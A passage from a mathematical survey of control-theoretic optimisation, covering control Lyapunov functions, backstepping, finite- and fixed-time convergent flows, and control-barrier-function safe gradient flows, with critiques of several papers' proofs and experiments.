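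Take V = ½‖g‖². Then dV/dt = p·u with p = Hg. Without a limit on u this rate has no minimum, so Ross restricts the input to an ellipsoid u·Mu ≤ Δ, where M is a positive definite matrix and Δ > 0. A linear function is smallest on the boundary of the ellipsoid, at the point where the outward normal Mu is opposite to p. Therefore

u = −σM⁻¹Hg, with σ = √(Δ/(p·M⁻¹p))

and V falls at the rate √(Δ p·M⁻¹p) unless Hg = 0. The matrix M determines the direction, and Δ only the speed. The table shows three choices, with the directions they give from (10, 1) on f(w) = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), where g = (10, 10).

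| M | Update | Method | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | −σHg | gradient descent on V | (−1, −10) |
| H | −σg | gradient descent on f | (−1, −1) |
| H² | −σH⁻¹g | Newton's method | (−10, −1), straight to the minimiser |

Choosing M = H requires a positive definite Hessian. Choosing M = H² requires only an invertible one.

Recovering familiar methods in this way is weak evidence for the theory, because M can be chosen freely. For any direction u that lowers V, some positive definite M satisfies Mu = −p, so the construction can produce every such direction and gives no rule for choosing among them.

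It also replaces one minimisation problem with another at every instant. Ross raises this objection in a longer version of *An Optimal Control Theory for Accelerated Optimization* (2019) and answers that the new problem can be easier, because the rate of change of V is linear in the input.

### Controlling the acceleration

Ross obtains momentum methods in the same 2019 work by controlling the acceleration instead of the velocity:

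dw/dt = v and dv/dt = u

Let λ = −∇f(w), so that dλ/dt = −Hv. The Lyapunov candidate is

V(λ, v) = (a/2)‖λ‖² + (b/2)‖v‖² + cλ·v, with a > 0, b > 0 and ab > c²

and its rate of change is

dV/dt = −(aλ + cv)·Hv + (cλ + bv)·u

There is now a drift, and the input has no effect on V when cλ + bv = 0. Substituting λ = −(b/c)v into the remaining term gives

dV/dt = ((ab − c²)/c) v·Hv

Since ab − c² is positive, V falls there for every nonzero v if c is negative and H is positive definite. A negative c makes V smaller when the velocity points downhill. If c were 0, both terms of dV/dt would vanish when the parameters are at rest on a slope, so V could not fall.

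Minimising dV/dt over the ellipsoid u·Mu ≤ Δ gives

u = −M⁻¹(γ₁∇f(w) + γ₂v), with γ₁ = −cσ and γ₂ = bσ

If M is the identity, this is Polyak's momentum equation, in which the gradient pulls the parameters downhill and the term γ₂v acts as friction:

d²w/dt² = −γ₁∇f(w) − γ₂ dw/dt

If M = H, H⁻¹ multiplies both terms on the right, which gives an accelerated Newton method. A positive c would have reversed the sign of γ₁ and moved the parameters uphill.

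The input must also be strong enough to overcome the drift. With a = b = 1, c = −½, M the identity and a constant σ, V decreases at every state on a quadratic loss only if σ > 2L/3, where L is the largest curvature. This threshold is about 6.7 for the loss in the table, but Polyak's equation converges on that loss for every positive σ.

The restriction comes from the choice of V. The mechanical energy γ₁f(w) + ½‖v‖² falls at the rate γ₂‖v‖² regardless of the Hessian. It stops falling when v = 0, but LaSalle's invariance principle covers that case because the parameters immediately start moving again if the gradient is nonzero. Ross notes that the principle can relax the conditions on V.

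Adding a third term, −γ₃Hv, to the input cancels the troublesome part of the drift. If γ₃ = a/|c| and γ₂/γ₁ = b/|c|, then

dV/dt = −((ab − c²)/|c|) v·Hv − (γ₂/b)‖cλ + bv‖²

which is negative for any positive γ₁ as long as H is positive definite. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along the path, so a discrete algorithm can replace it with the difference between two successive gradients and never compute a Hessian. The resulting update has the form of Nesterov's accelerated method. However, the argument supplies neither Nesterov's momentum schedule nor the rate n^(−2), because it shows only that V falls. The differential equation was not new either. Alvarez and colleagues had studied it in 2002, and Shi and colleagues had obtained it from Nesterov's method in 2018.

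### Search Lyapunov functions and constraints

Ross (2026), in *On the Mathematics of the Natural Physics of Optimization*, extends the construction to constrained problems. Suppose the parameters must satisfy h(w) = 0. At a solution where ∇h is nonzero, some multiplier ν satisfies ∇f + ν∇h = 0, and the constraint holds. Ross measures the violation of both conditions:

S = ½‖∇f + ν∇h‖² + ½h²

The inputs are now the velocities of w and ν. S is a search Lyapunov function, which is a CLF for the optimality conditions. Decreasing S must drive the violation of these conditions to zero, while w only has to stay bounded.

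One example is minimising ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) subject to w₁ + w₂ = 1. At the origin with ν = 0, the loss is zero and S = ½. At the solution (10/11, 1/11), the loss is 5/11 and S = 0. An algorithm that starts at the origin must raise the loss to reach the solution, so S can serve as the Lyapunov function here but the loss cannot.

Minimising dS/dt over an ellipsoid again produces known methods. If M is the square of the matrix that Newton's method would use on the optimality conditions, the result is sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for constrained problems. Ross says this result followed from the choice of S and M and was not a goal of the derivation.

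Another choice of M gives the Arrow–Hurwicz–Uzawa method, which moves w down the gradient of f + νh and ν up it. Ross corrects the original 2019 theory on this method. Its M is not symmetric, so the admissible inputs need not be bounded and convergence does not follow. For example, for the problem of minimising w subject to w = 0, the method gives dw/dt = −(1 + ν) and dν/dt = w, and (w, ν) circles (0, −1) forever instead of converging.

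Ross also expresses the decrease of S as a Hamilton–Jacobi inequality. Let z collect all the state variables, with dz/dt = F(z, u). Away from the target, S must satisfy

∂S/∂t + min over u of ∇S·F(z, u) < 0

In optimal control, the lowest total remaining cost from each state satisfies a similar equation, with the running cost added inside the minimum and zero on the right. If S satisfies the inequality, the designer can therefore define a running cost that makes this equation hold, and S becomes the lowest total cost for that problem. In this approach, called inverse optimality, the designer picks the solution first and the cost afterwards.

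The convergence proof has a gap. Ross infers that S tends to zero from the fact that it falls at every step, but a falling sequence can level off above zero. Gradient descent on f(w) = w²/2 from w = 1 with step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on lowers S at every step, yet w converges to ½. Ross's algorithm avoids this failure by choosing the step size that lowers S the most. A general proof still needs a minimum rate of decrease, which Ross includes in the definition of S but does not use in the proof.

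The minimum of S is known to be zero, whereas the lowest loss is usually unknown. An algorithm can therefore stop when S is small enough, and Ross uses S/(−dS/dt) as a first guess for the step size.

### Backstepping

Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *A Backstepping Framework for Unconstrained Accelerated Optimization Algorithms*, build the Lyapunov function and the input together, in two stages. They first pretend that they can set the velocity directly and choose a virtual control, the velocity they would like, such as −k₁∇f(w). The actual velocity differs from it by

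e = v + k₁∇f(w)

They then choose the acceleration so that this error dies out:

u = −k₂e − ∇f(w) − k₁Hv

With V = f(w) − f* + ½‖e‖², the terms containing ∇f·e cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −k₁‖∇f(w)‖² − k₂‖e‖²

The resulting equation has the same three terms as Ross's Nesterov-type flow, but the proof does not require an invertible Hessian. Chen and colleagues assume a convex L-smooth loss and prove that the gradient tends to zero. This result also holds without convexity, because the formula for dV/dt does not depend on convexity and the remaining bounds hold for any twice differentiable L-smooth loss that is bounded below. Without convexity, however, the limit may be a saddle point.

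The idea of steering an algorithm towards a preferred relation between position and velocity is slightly older. *A New Perspective of Accelerated Gradient Methods* (2023) derives an accelerated method by stabilising the set of states that satisfy such a relation. Backstepping provides a design procedure that also handles algorithms with extra memory. Chen and colleagues add the accumulated gradient as a state and recover a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) optimiser, which responds to the gradient, its running total and its rate of change.

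If the loss is μ-strongly convex, V shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least min{2μk₁, 2k₂}. Chen and colleagues state a higher rate, which they obtain by adding a multiple of f − f* to a cost function, but the update does not depend on that term, so adding it cannot speed up convergence.

In simulations on ten functions of two variables, the gradient went to zero every time, even on three functions that the theorem doesn't cover because their curvature is unbounded. Chen and colleagues did not compare the flows with other methods or count gradient evaluations, so the tests support convergence but not acceleration.

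### What "optimal" means

The backstepping law is inverse optimal in a sense that Chen and colleagues work out explicitly. It minimises the final value of V plus the integral over time of

k₁‖∇f‖² + (k₂/2)‖e‖² + (1/(2k₂))‖u + k₁Hv + ∇f‖²

This holds because the running cost plus dV/dt is a perfect square, (1/(2k₂))‖u + k₁Hv + ∇f + k₂e‖², so the total cost is at least the initial V. The two are equal only if the square is always zero, which means u follows the backstepping law.

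The cost depends on the virtual control that the designer has already chosen, because it contains e. Chen and colleagues emphasise this limitation and show that any velocity perpendicular to the gradient can be added to the virtual control without changing how fast the loss falls in the first stage. For example, on f(w) = ½‖w‖² in two dimensions, the virtual control −w could become −w + 10(−w₂, w₁), which makes w spiral around the minimum. The corresponding backstepping law is also optimal, but for a different cost.

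They therefore require the virtual control to be optimal too, for a cost fixed in advance. For example, the velocity s = −k∇f is optimal if the running cost is ‖s‖²/(2k) + (k/2)‖∇f‖² and the final cost is the loss. This makes both stages optimal, but the cost is again one for which completing the square gives the desired answer. It does not include gradient evaluations or elapsed time.

### Saddle points and flat directions

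Neural networks violate the assumption that the Hessian is positive definite. For the two-weight network with loss f = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², V = ½‖∇f‖² is zero at the saddle as well as at the minima. From (0.1, 0.1), gradient flow converges to the minimiser (1, 1), but V rises from about 0.01 to 0.15 before it falls. The Newton flow, which Ross's construction gives for M = H², lowers V from the outset but converges to the saddle, and the loss rises from 0.49 to 0.5. M is a valid choice because the Hessian is invertible along the whole path. Ross promises convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, and such points include saddles.

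Large networks also tend to have flat directions, along which the loss does not change and the Hessian is singular. Newton's formula is then undefined, because it inverts the Hessian. *Optimization Methods Rooting in Optimal Control* (2023) presents a different control-based algorithm that tolerates a singular Hessian and converges faster than gradient descent. The backstepping flow also tolerates a singular Hessian. In networks with units of the form max(x, 0), the loss has kinks where the Hessian does not exist. Ross leaves extending the theory to such losses as an open problem.

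### From a flow to steps

Bhaya and Kaszkurewicz quote a theorem by Boggs that gives conditions under which a function that decreases along a flow also decreases under finite steps. If the flow is dw/dt = −G(w), V is K-smooth, and ∇V·G ≥ c‖G‖² for some c > 0, then V also decreases for step sizes below 2c/K. Gradient descent with V = f − f* has c = 1 and K = L, which gives the familiar limit 2/L.

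For Newton's method there may be no such constant c. For example, on the convex one-parameter loss with derivative arctan(w), the Newton flow converges to zero from every start, but full Newton steps from w = 2 lead to −3.54, then to 13.95, and diverge. Bhaya and Kaszkurewicz replace the gradient with its linear approximation and find that scaling the Newton step by any factor between 0 and 2 then lowers V, but they point out that the true residual differs. Ross's first guess for the step size is half a Newton step, which in this example moves w from 2 to −0.77 and lowers V. In general, Ross avoids the problem by checking that S decreases at each actual step instead of simulating the flow.

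Finite steps also limit the benefit of a fast flow. In the backstepping design, multiplying large gains k₁ and k₂ by ten makes the flow about ten times as fast on a strongly convex quadratic loss. The simplest discretisation then needs steps about a tenth as long, so the number of gradient evaluations hardly changes.

Even with a perfect discretisation, choosing the input that lowers V fastest at each instant may not give the fastest route to the target. Ross notes that it does if V is the minimum time needed to reach the target, but that function is usually unknown.

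## Convergence within a bounded time

On the loss f(w) = w²/2, gradient flow gives w(t) = e^(−t)w(0). The parameter gets as close to zero as we like but never arrives. A different flow does arrive:

dw/dt = −sign(w)

The sign is 1 for positive w, −1 for negative w and 0 at zero. The parameter now moves at speed 1 until it reaches zero at time |w(0)|, then stays there. Unlike gradient flow, the sign flow does not slow down as the gradient shrinks.

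### The condition for arriving

Control theorists call this finite-time convergence. The standard way to prove it is to find a Lyapunov function V that satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −cV^a, with c > 0 and 0 < a < 1

With a = 1 this would be the familiar condition for exponential convergence. With a below 1, V^a is much larger than V when V is small, so the decrease stays strong near the target. As long as V is positive, the chain rule gives

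d/dt V^(1−a) = (1−a)V^(−a) dV/dt ≤ −c(1−a)

V^(1−a) therefore falls at least at a constant rate, and it reaches zero at a time

T ≤ V(0)^(1−a) / (c(1−a))

For the sign flow, V = w²/2 changes at the rate −|w| = −√2 V^(1/2), which gives a settling-time bound of exactly |w(0)|.

A flow with a smooth velocity cannot reach its target in finite time, because its trajectories never meet and resting at the target is itself a trajectory. The sign flow's velocity jumps at zero, so the usual theory of differential equations does not cover it. Romero and Benosman (2020), in *Time-Varying Continuous-Time Optimization with Pre-Defined Finite-Time Stability*, prove the bound for such flows too. The paper lets the velocity at a jump take any value between its limits on either side, so w can rest at zero.

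### Fixed and prescribed time

The bound grows with V(0), so a distant start can take arbitrarily long. Adding a second power of V removes this dependence:

dV/dt ≤ −c₁V^a − c₂V^b, with 0 < a < 1 < b

T ≤ 1/(c₁(1−a)) + 1/(c₂(b−1))

When V is large, the term with b dominates and brings V down to 1 within time 1/(c₂(b−1)), however large V was at the start. The term with a then takes V from 1 to 0 within time 1/(c₁(1−a)). The sum of these two times bounds the convergence time for every starting value, which is called fixed-time convergence. For example, dw/dt = −sign(w)(1 + w²) reaches zero at time arctan|w(0)|, which is less than 1.58 even if w starts at a million. The general bound for this example is 2.12.

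In prescribed-time convergence, the user chooses the deadline T, and a gain that grows with time enforces it:

dV/dt ≤ −(m/(T−t))V, which gives V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 − t/T)^m

Abdel Aal, Özbek and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Optimization with a Prescribed Finite-Time Convergence Using a Time Varying Feedback*, apply this idea to gradient flow:

dw/dt = −k (T/(T−t))^r ∇f(w)

where r is a positive integer. If the loss satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ, then for r = 1

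f(w(t)) − f* ≤ (f(w(0)) − f*)(1 − t/T)^(2μkT)

In simulations on two standard test functions, the parameters reached the minimum by the chosen deadline. Abdel Aal and colleagues show no runs of other methods for comparison. The guarantee can be weak until just before the deadline. They used T = 10 and k = 0.05 on the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley for which they give μ = 0.1. When 99 per cent of the time has passed, the bound still allows 63 per cent of the initial gap to remain with r = 1, but only 0.005 per cent with r = 2.

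Mudrik and colleagues put all these laws into one formula:

dw/dt = −σ(V, t) ∇V/‖∇V‖²

This makes V fall at exactly the rate σ, as long as ∇V is nonzero wherever V is positive. The user picks σ = cV for exponential convergence, cV^a for finite time, c₁V^a + c₂V^b for fixed time, or mV/(T−t) for prescribed time. The direction of motion depends only on V, so trajectories from the same start follow the same curve under all four laws, but at different speeds.

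### Normalised and rescaled gradient flows

In 2006, Jorge Cortés proposed dividing the gradient by its length:

dw/dt = −∇f(w)/‖∇f(w)‖

Cortés also proposed taking the sign of each component, which for one parameter gives the sign flow. For a loss that is μ-strongly convex near its minimiser, the normalised flow arrives within ‖∇f(w(0))‖/μ. Under the PL inequality, V = f − f* falls at the rate ‖∇f‖ ≥ √(2μV), so the condition holds with a = ½ and

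T ≤ √(2(f(w(0)) − f*)/μ)

This is the same as the PL bound on the length of gradient flow's path, because the normalised flow follows that path at speed 1. On f(w) = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) from (10, 1), the normalised flow takes 10.24 units of time. The PL bound is 10.49, and Cortés's bound is 14.14.

Romero and Benosman (2020), in *Finite-Time Convergence in Continuous-Time Optimization*, study a family that includes both gradient flow and the normalised flow:

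dw/dt = −c∇f(w) / ‖∇f(w)‖^((q−2)/(q−1))

With c = 1, q = 2 gives gradient flow and q = ∞ the normalised flow. Whether it arrives depends on how flat the loss is near its minimum. A loss is gradient dominated of order p if

((p−1)/p) ‖∇f(w)‖^(p/(p−1)) ≥ μ^(1/(p−1)) (f(w) − f*)

For p = 2 this is the PL inequality, and larger p allows flatter minima. Romero and Benosman prove that the flow reaches a strict local minimiser in finite time if q > p and it starts close enough to that minimiser. On f(w) = |w|³/3, which has p = 3, with c = 2 and w(0) = 0.75, the flow reaches the minimum at time 0.51 for q = 10 and 3.69 for q = 3.3. For q = 3 the convergence is only exponential. To set the time in advance, the user must know μ and p, and they note that bounding p appears intractable for most losses.

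Their second-order flow avoids this problem. With H the Hessian,

dw/dt = −(‖∇f(w(0))‖/T) H⁻¹∇f(w)/‖∇f(w)‖

makes the length of the gradient fall at a constant rate and reach zero exactly at T. The user has to measure only the initial gradient, although the proof again requires strong convexity near the minimiser. In simulations on the Rosenbrock function with T = 1, the flow arrived on time from all four starting points.

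Chen, Wei and Chen (2021), in *Finite-time and Fixed-time Convergence in Continuous-time Optimization*, divide the gradient by its squared length, so that dw/dt = −ρ∇f/‖∇f‖². The loss then falls at the constant rate ρ, and on any smooth convex loss with a minimiser, the flow reaches the minimum at time (f(w(0)) − f*)/ρ. This result does not require the PL inequality, but the flow's speed is ρ/‖∇f‖, which grows without limit near the minimum.

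The same method works for flows other than gradient flows. In *From Exponential to Finite/Fixed-Time Stability*, Ozaslan and Jovanović (2024) consider any exponentially stable flow dw/dt = F(w) whose velocity changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. They use the original Lyapunov function to prove that dividing F by ‖F‖^λ, with λ between 0 and 1, makes the flow converge in finite time. *A Survey on Finite-, Fixed-, and Prescribed-Time Convergent Optimization Algorithms* (Abdel Aal, Özbek and Chen, 2025) describes fixed-time versions that add a second term to speed up the flow far from the minimum. It calls the progression from asymptotic to prescribed time a systematic improvement in optimisation theory. The continuous-time guarantees do improve, but the improvement comes from moving faster along an existing path in all of these constructions except the Newton-type flow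 and the sign flow in several dimensions.

### A settling time for deep networks

Rankawat, Rankawat and Oza (2020), in *A priori guarantees of finite-time convergence for Deep Neural Networks*, claim that a settling time can be computed before training begins. They start with a single neuron whose output is y = s(z), where z = w·x + b and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Let r = y − y* be the error on one training example. The Lyapunov function is E = |r|^(1+α)/(1+α), with α between 0 and 1, and the update is

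dw_i/dt = −k_i sign(x_i) sign(r) / s′(z)

Dividing by the slope s′(z) cancels the sigmoid's effect, so |r| falls at the constant rate Σ k_i|x_i| and reaches zero at time |r(0)|/Σ k_i|x_i|. This is in effect the sign flow applied to the output error.

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, that at least one is greater in magnitude than a known γ > 0, and that e^z stays bounded. The last assumption restricts the weights. It fails if the target is 0 or 1, the usual labels in classification, because a sigmoid reaches those values only at infinity. For example, with one input x = 1, k = 1 and target 1, the error of a neuron that starts at z = 0 reaches zero at time 0.5, when its weight becomes infinite. The theorem also covers only one training example, and reducing the error on one example can increase it on another.

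For a deep network, let g_i be the derivative of E with respect to weight i. The update is

dw_i/dt = −k_i sign(g_i)|g_i|^α E^β, with α + β < 1

and therefore

dE/dt = −E^β Σ k_i|g_i|^(1+α)

Rankawat and colleagues obtain the finite-time condition by replacing the sum with a positive constant, on the assumption that some unit feeding each layer has an activation larger than γ. But g_i is the product of that activation and the sensitivity of E to the receiving unit's input, and this second factor has no positive lower bound. At an output unit its size is s′|r|^α, which goes to zero as the error does. The inequality therefore fails near zero error, where the proof of finite-time convergence most depends on it.

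The proof can be repaired for a single example. If the slopes at the output units and one activation in the last hidden layer stay above positive constants, the output layer's terms alone give dE/dt ≤ −c′E^(α+β). Since α + β is below 1, the error still reaches zero in finite time, but with a different settling-time bound. The repair fails with many examples because their gradients can cancel while the total error is still positive.

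The experiments fit this diagnosis. A multi-layer network trained on Boston house prices settled at a nonzero loss, which Rankawat and colleagues attribute to a constant bias that their framework cannot handle. It converged in 145 seconds, compared with 179 for the squared loss and 155 for the absolute loss. For a single neuron classifying two species of iris, the theoretical bound was about 20,224 seconds and the measured time was 0.0155 seconds. These numbers are not really comparable because the bound is in units of flow time, and the step size and the computer determine how many seconds one unit takes. Rankawat and colleagues suggest restating the result in epochs (passes through the data).

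### What a step costs

Multiplying the right-hand side of the sign flow by k divides its settling time by k. A computer has to take discrete steps, however, and the simplest scheme, Euler's method, gives

w(t+1) = w(t) − η sign(w(t))

If the parameter starts at w = 1 and η = 0.3, it moves to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, then alternates between −0.2 and 0.1 forever. In general, it ends up oscillating within η of zero unless it lands exactly on zero. Speeding up the flow by a factor of k widens the oscillation by the same factor. Undoing this requires shorter time steps, which cancel the speed-up, as with larger gains in the backstepping design.

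Fixed-time flows have the opposite problem, because their discrete versions can diverge when started far from the target. With time steps of 0.01, Euler's method for dw/dt = −sign(w)(1 + w²) moves w from 1,000 to about −9,000 and then diverges. A smaller step only increases the starting distance at which this happens. The continuous flow reaches zero within 1.58 time units from every starting point, but no constant step size makes the discrete version stable from every starting point.

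Ushiyama, Sato and Matsuo (2025), in *Essential Convergence Rates of Continuous-Time Models for Optimization Methods*, analyse this trade-off for gains that depend only on time. Even dw/dt = −t∇f(w), which is gradient flow with time sped up, has the 1/t² rate of Nesterov's accelerated method. They propose measuring every flow in a standard time, scaled so that the largest eigenvalue of its linearised dynamics eventually has magnitude 1. Under suitable assumptions, they prove that a discretisation with a bounded stability region, such as Euler's method, cannot advance by more than a fixed amount of standard time per step in the long run, however the flow's time is rescaled.

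Their theorem assumes unbounded time, so it does not cover prescribed-time flows, but we can calculate the effect of discretising these flows directly. An Euler step of length h with gain G is a gradient descent step with learning rate hG. For the flow of Abdel Aal and colleagues with r = 1, dividing the time T into N equal steps gives the learning rates kT/N, kT/(N−1), and so on up to kT. On f(w) = w²/2 with T = 10 and k = 0.05, the flow reaches zero at time 10. A hundred Euler steps leave 5.6 per cent of the initial distance, while a hundred steps of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 leave 0.003 per cent.

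Zhang, Benosman and colleagues (2020), in *First-Order Optimization Inspired from Finite-Time Convergent Flows*, study Euler's method for the rescaled flows of Romero and Benosman. They show that the discrete path stays close to the flow if the steps are small enough, but they do not say how small. With an explicit step size, they prove only that the optimality gap shrinks by a constant factor per step, and for q = 2 this factor is the same as for gradient descent. This result assumes p = q, a case in which even the flow is only guaranteed to converge exponentially.

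Zhang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers. Their methods converged about 40 minutes sooner on average than stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a popular adaptive method, with similar final accuracy. However, they used q = 2.1, which divides the gradient by its length to the power 0.09. Even when the gradient has length 0.01, this raises the learning rate by only 50%, so the result is weak evidence that finite-time convergence helps.

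Better discretisations may exist. Abdel Aal describes an implicit scheme by Polyakov and colleagues that preserves finite- and fixed-time convergence, but using it for optimisation requires knowing the minimiser in advance. The survey lists practical discretisation and robustness to noisy gradients as open problems.

Without a speed limit or a penalty per step, a settling time can be made as short as the user likes, so it depends on the chosen time scale as much as on the algorithm. With a speed limit of 1, the minimum time from (10, 1) to the origin is 10.05, equal to the straight-line distance, and the normalised flow's time of 10.24 is within 2 per cent of that.

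## Keeping parameters inside a safe set during training

A convergence proof establishes where training ends, and a settling-time bound limits how long it takes, but neither restricts the parameters along the way. Those intermediate values matter if someone may stop training early, or if a robot acts on the current parameters while it is still learning. Safety here means that every intermediate parameter vector satisfies stated constraints. Control theorists call an algorithm that is safe in this sense "anytime" because its user can stop it at any moment and have parameters that satisfy the constraints.

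Let the safe set C contain all parameters w with c(w) ≤ 0, where c is a differentiable function that describes the constraint. The task is to make C forward invariant while still letting the learner lower its loss.

### The control barrier condition

A barrier certificate never rises along any trajectory. Using c itself as the certificate would forbid every move towards the boundary, even from deep inside the safe set. A control barrier function (CBF) allows such moves but limits their speed. The function c is a CBF for the learner dw/dt = F(w, u) if there is a constant α > 0 such that, for every w in C and just outside it, some admissible input u satisfies

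∇c(w)·F(w, u) ≤ −αc(w)

The left-hand side is dc/dt. Deep inside C, c is very negative and may rise quickly. At the boundary c is zero and may not rise at all. If the inputs satisfy the condition all along a path, then

d/dt (e^(αt) c(w(t))) = e^(αt) (dc/dt + αc) ≤ 0

and therefore

c(w(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) c(w(0))

If c starts at or below zero, it stays there, which makes C forward invariant. If c starts above zero, the violation shrinks exponentially.

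Forward invariance requires less than the CBF condition. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates Nagumo's theorem that, if the flow is Lipschitz and ∇c is nonzero on the boundary, C is forward invariant exactly when c does not rise along the flow at boundary points. The CBF condition also restricts motion inside C, so the learner slows down gradually instead of stopping abruptly at the edge.

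### The safe gradient flow

Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, start from gradient flow and add a correcting input along the gradient of the constraint:

dw/dt = −∇f(w) − u∇c(w), with u ≥ 0

Under this flow c changes at the rate −∇c·∇f − u‖∇c‖². The CBF condition requires this rate to be at most −αc, which means

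u ≥ (αc − ∇c·∇f) / ‖∇c‖²

The safe gradient flow uses the smallest nonnegative u that satisfies this inequality. Far from the boundary, u is usually zero, so the learner follows plain gradient flow.

With several constraints c₁, …, c_m, a single formula no longer works, because correcting for one constraint can worsen another. The flow instead finds its velocity v = dw/dt at each instant by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints:

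minimise ½‖v + ∇f(w)‖² subject to ∇c_i(w)·v ≤ −αc_i(w) for every i

The solution is the velocity closest to −∇f(w) that satisfies every barrier condition. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that this gives the same flow as choosing the smallest total correction, and that the program's Lagrange multipliers can serve as the inputs u_i.

### One parameter and one constraint

For the loss (w − 2)² with the constraint w ≤ 1, plain gradient flow is dw/dt = 2(2 − w). Starting from w = 0, the solution is w(t) = 2 − 2e^(−2t), which crosses 1 at time ½·ln 2, or about 0.35.

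Here c(w) = w − 1, and the barrier condition is dw/dt ≤ α(1 − w). The safe flow moves at whichever velocity is smaller:

dw/dt = min{2(2 − w), α(1 − w)}

With α = 1 the second term is smaller for every w below 3, so dw/dt = 1 − w and w(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which approaches 1 without reaching it. The correcting input is u = 3 − w, which falls from 3 at the start towards 2. That limit is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, the correction needed to hold w at 1 against the gradient of the loss.

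A larger α delays the braking. With α = 10, the learner follows plain gradient flow up to 0.75 and only then slows down. At time 1 its distance from the boundary is about 0.0001, compared with 0.37 for α = 1. As α grows, the velocity at each safe point tends to that of projected gradient flow, which leaves the velocity unchanged until the learner reaches the boundary and then removes the part that points outwards. In the example, projected flow reaches 1 in finite time, at time 0.35, but its velocity then jumps from 2 to 0.

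The flow also converges to the safe set from an unsafe start. If w starts at 2, where the loss is zero, and α = 1, then w(t) = 1 + e^(−t). The loss rises towards 1 as the violation shrinks towards zero.

### What Allibhoy and Cortés prove

The main assumption behind the safe gradient flow is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition. For inequality constraints, it requires that at every safe w, some direction strictly decreases every constraint function that equals zero there. Under this condition, the flow is well defined on the safe set C and in a neighbourhood of it, C is forward invariant, and trajectories that start outside C but close to it converge to C.

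The flow's resting points in C are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, the constrained counterpart of critical points. At a KKT point, ∇f + Σ u_i∇c_i = 0 for some u_i ≥ 0, and u_i is zero unless c_i is zero. Inside C the loss is a Lyapunov function, because

df/dt = −‖v‖² + α Σ u_i c_i ≤ −‖v‖²

A local minimiser with no other KKT point nearby therefore attracts all safe starting points close to it. For it to attract unsafe starting points as well, a stronger version of the condition must hold, one that also covers violated constraints. From an unsafe starting point the loss may have to rise, so it cannot serve as the Lyapunov function. Allibhoy and Cortés instead use the loss plus a large multiple of the constraint violations.

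Convergence is exponential if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, their multipliers are positive, and the Lagrangian f + Σ u_i c_i curves upwards along the constraint surface. Near the minimiser, the flow approaches the active constraints at rate α and moves along them at rates set by that curvature, so raising α speeds up only the approach to the constraints.

A global theorem applies when the safe set C is bounded and the functions are real-analytic. If the gradients of the active constraints are also independent everywhere in C and α is large enough, every trajectory that starts in C or sufficiently near it converges to a KKT point. That point may be a saddle, as with unconstrained gradient flow. The theorem does not cover the kinked losses of networks with max(x, 0) units.

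### Finite steps

A computer replaces the continuous flow with discrete steps w + ηv, so the invariance proof no longer applies. In the example, with α = 10 and η = 0.2, a step from 0.75 lands at 1.25, outside the safe set. Keeping η at or below 1/α prevents this when the constraint is linear. In numerical experiments, Allibhoy and Cortés also found that increasing α narrows the range of usable step sizes.

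Curved constraints are harder to handle. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) illustrates this with the loss f(w) = w₂ on the unit disc, c(w) = ‖w‖² − 1. At the boundary point (1, 0), the quadratic program returns the velocity (0, −1), which is tangent to the circle, so a step of any length in that direction leaves the disc.

The remedy is to add a quadratic term to the barrier condition:

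∇c(w)·v ≤ −αc(w) − (β/2)‖v‖²

With β = 2 the velocity at (1, 0) becomes about (−0.29, −0.71), which points into the disc, and every step size up to 1 keeps the learner safe. In general, if c is L-smooth, the parabola bound from the analysis of gradient descent gives

c(w + ηv) ≤ (1 − αη)c(w) − (η/2)(β − Lη)‖v‖²

If w is safe and both η ≤ 1/α and η ≤ β/L hold, then each term on the right is at most zero, so the next w is also safe. By induction, so is every later w.

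This argument does not use the loss f, so poisoned training data can change the parameters' path within C but cannot move them outside it, provided that the trainer computes c and its gradient from something the attacker does not control. If an attacker's target parameter lies outside C, the minimum time to reach it is therefore infinite.

Since L is often unknown, Wang and Fazlyab try a step and shorten it until the constraints hold and the loss has fallen enough. They prove that a measure of the parameters' violation of the KKT conditions, averaged over k steps, falls in proportion to 1/k. A second version includes only the constraints close to their limits, which makes each program smaller.

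Parimi, Ramteke and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal-Manifold Annealed KKT Flows for Constrained Optimization*, object that solving a quadratic program at every instant takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of constraints, and that the worst-case running time has no bound. They instead give each multiplier its own differential equation, so the computation grows linearly. On two power-grid problems, their method came within 0.4 per cent of the best known solution without violating a constraint. The objection matters less for a learner with one constraint, because the quadratic program then has an explicit solution however many parameters there are.

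*Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (Gao and Martínez, 2026) adds momentum to safe gradient flow and proves invariance on strongly convex problems, using a safe set defined over both positions and velocities. The paper tests the method on a two-dimensional example.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy with parameters w chooses an agent's actions, and training adjusts w to increase the total reward. Let f(w) be minus the expected total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task, and let c(w) be the expected total safety cost. Neither has a known formula, so the algorithm runs the policy for N episodes and uses them to estimate c and the gradients of f and c.

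In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) used these estimates in the corrected program with β = 1. They tested it on two simulated robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. One robot could move in any direction, and its policy had 800 parameters. Training took 1,500 updates, each using 100 episodes of 50 steps. The other was a wheeled robot that had to steer, and its initial policy was usually unsafe.

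The comparison methods were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which also restricts each update, and a primal–dual method, which raises a multiplier while the constraint is violated and so corrects violations only after they occur. The table gives the average reward near the end of training and the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit.

| Method | Free-moving robot | Wheeled robot |
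|---|---|---|
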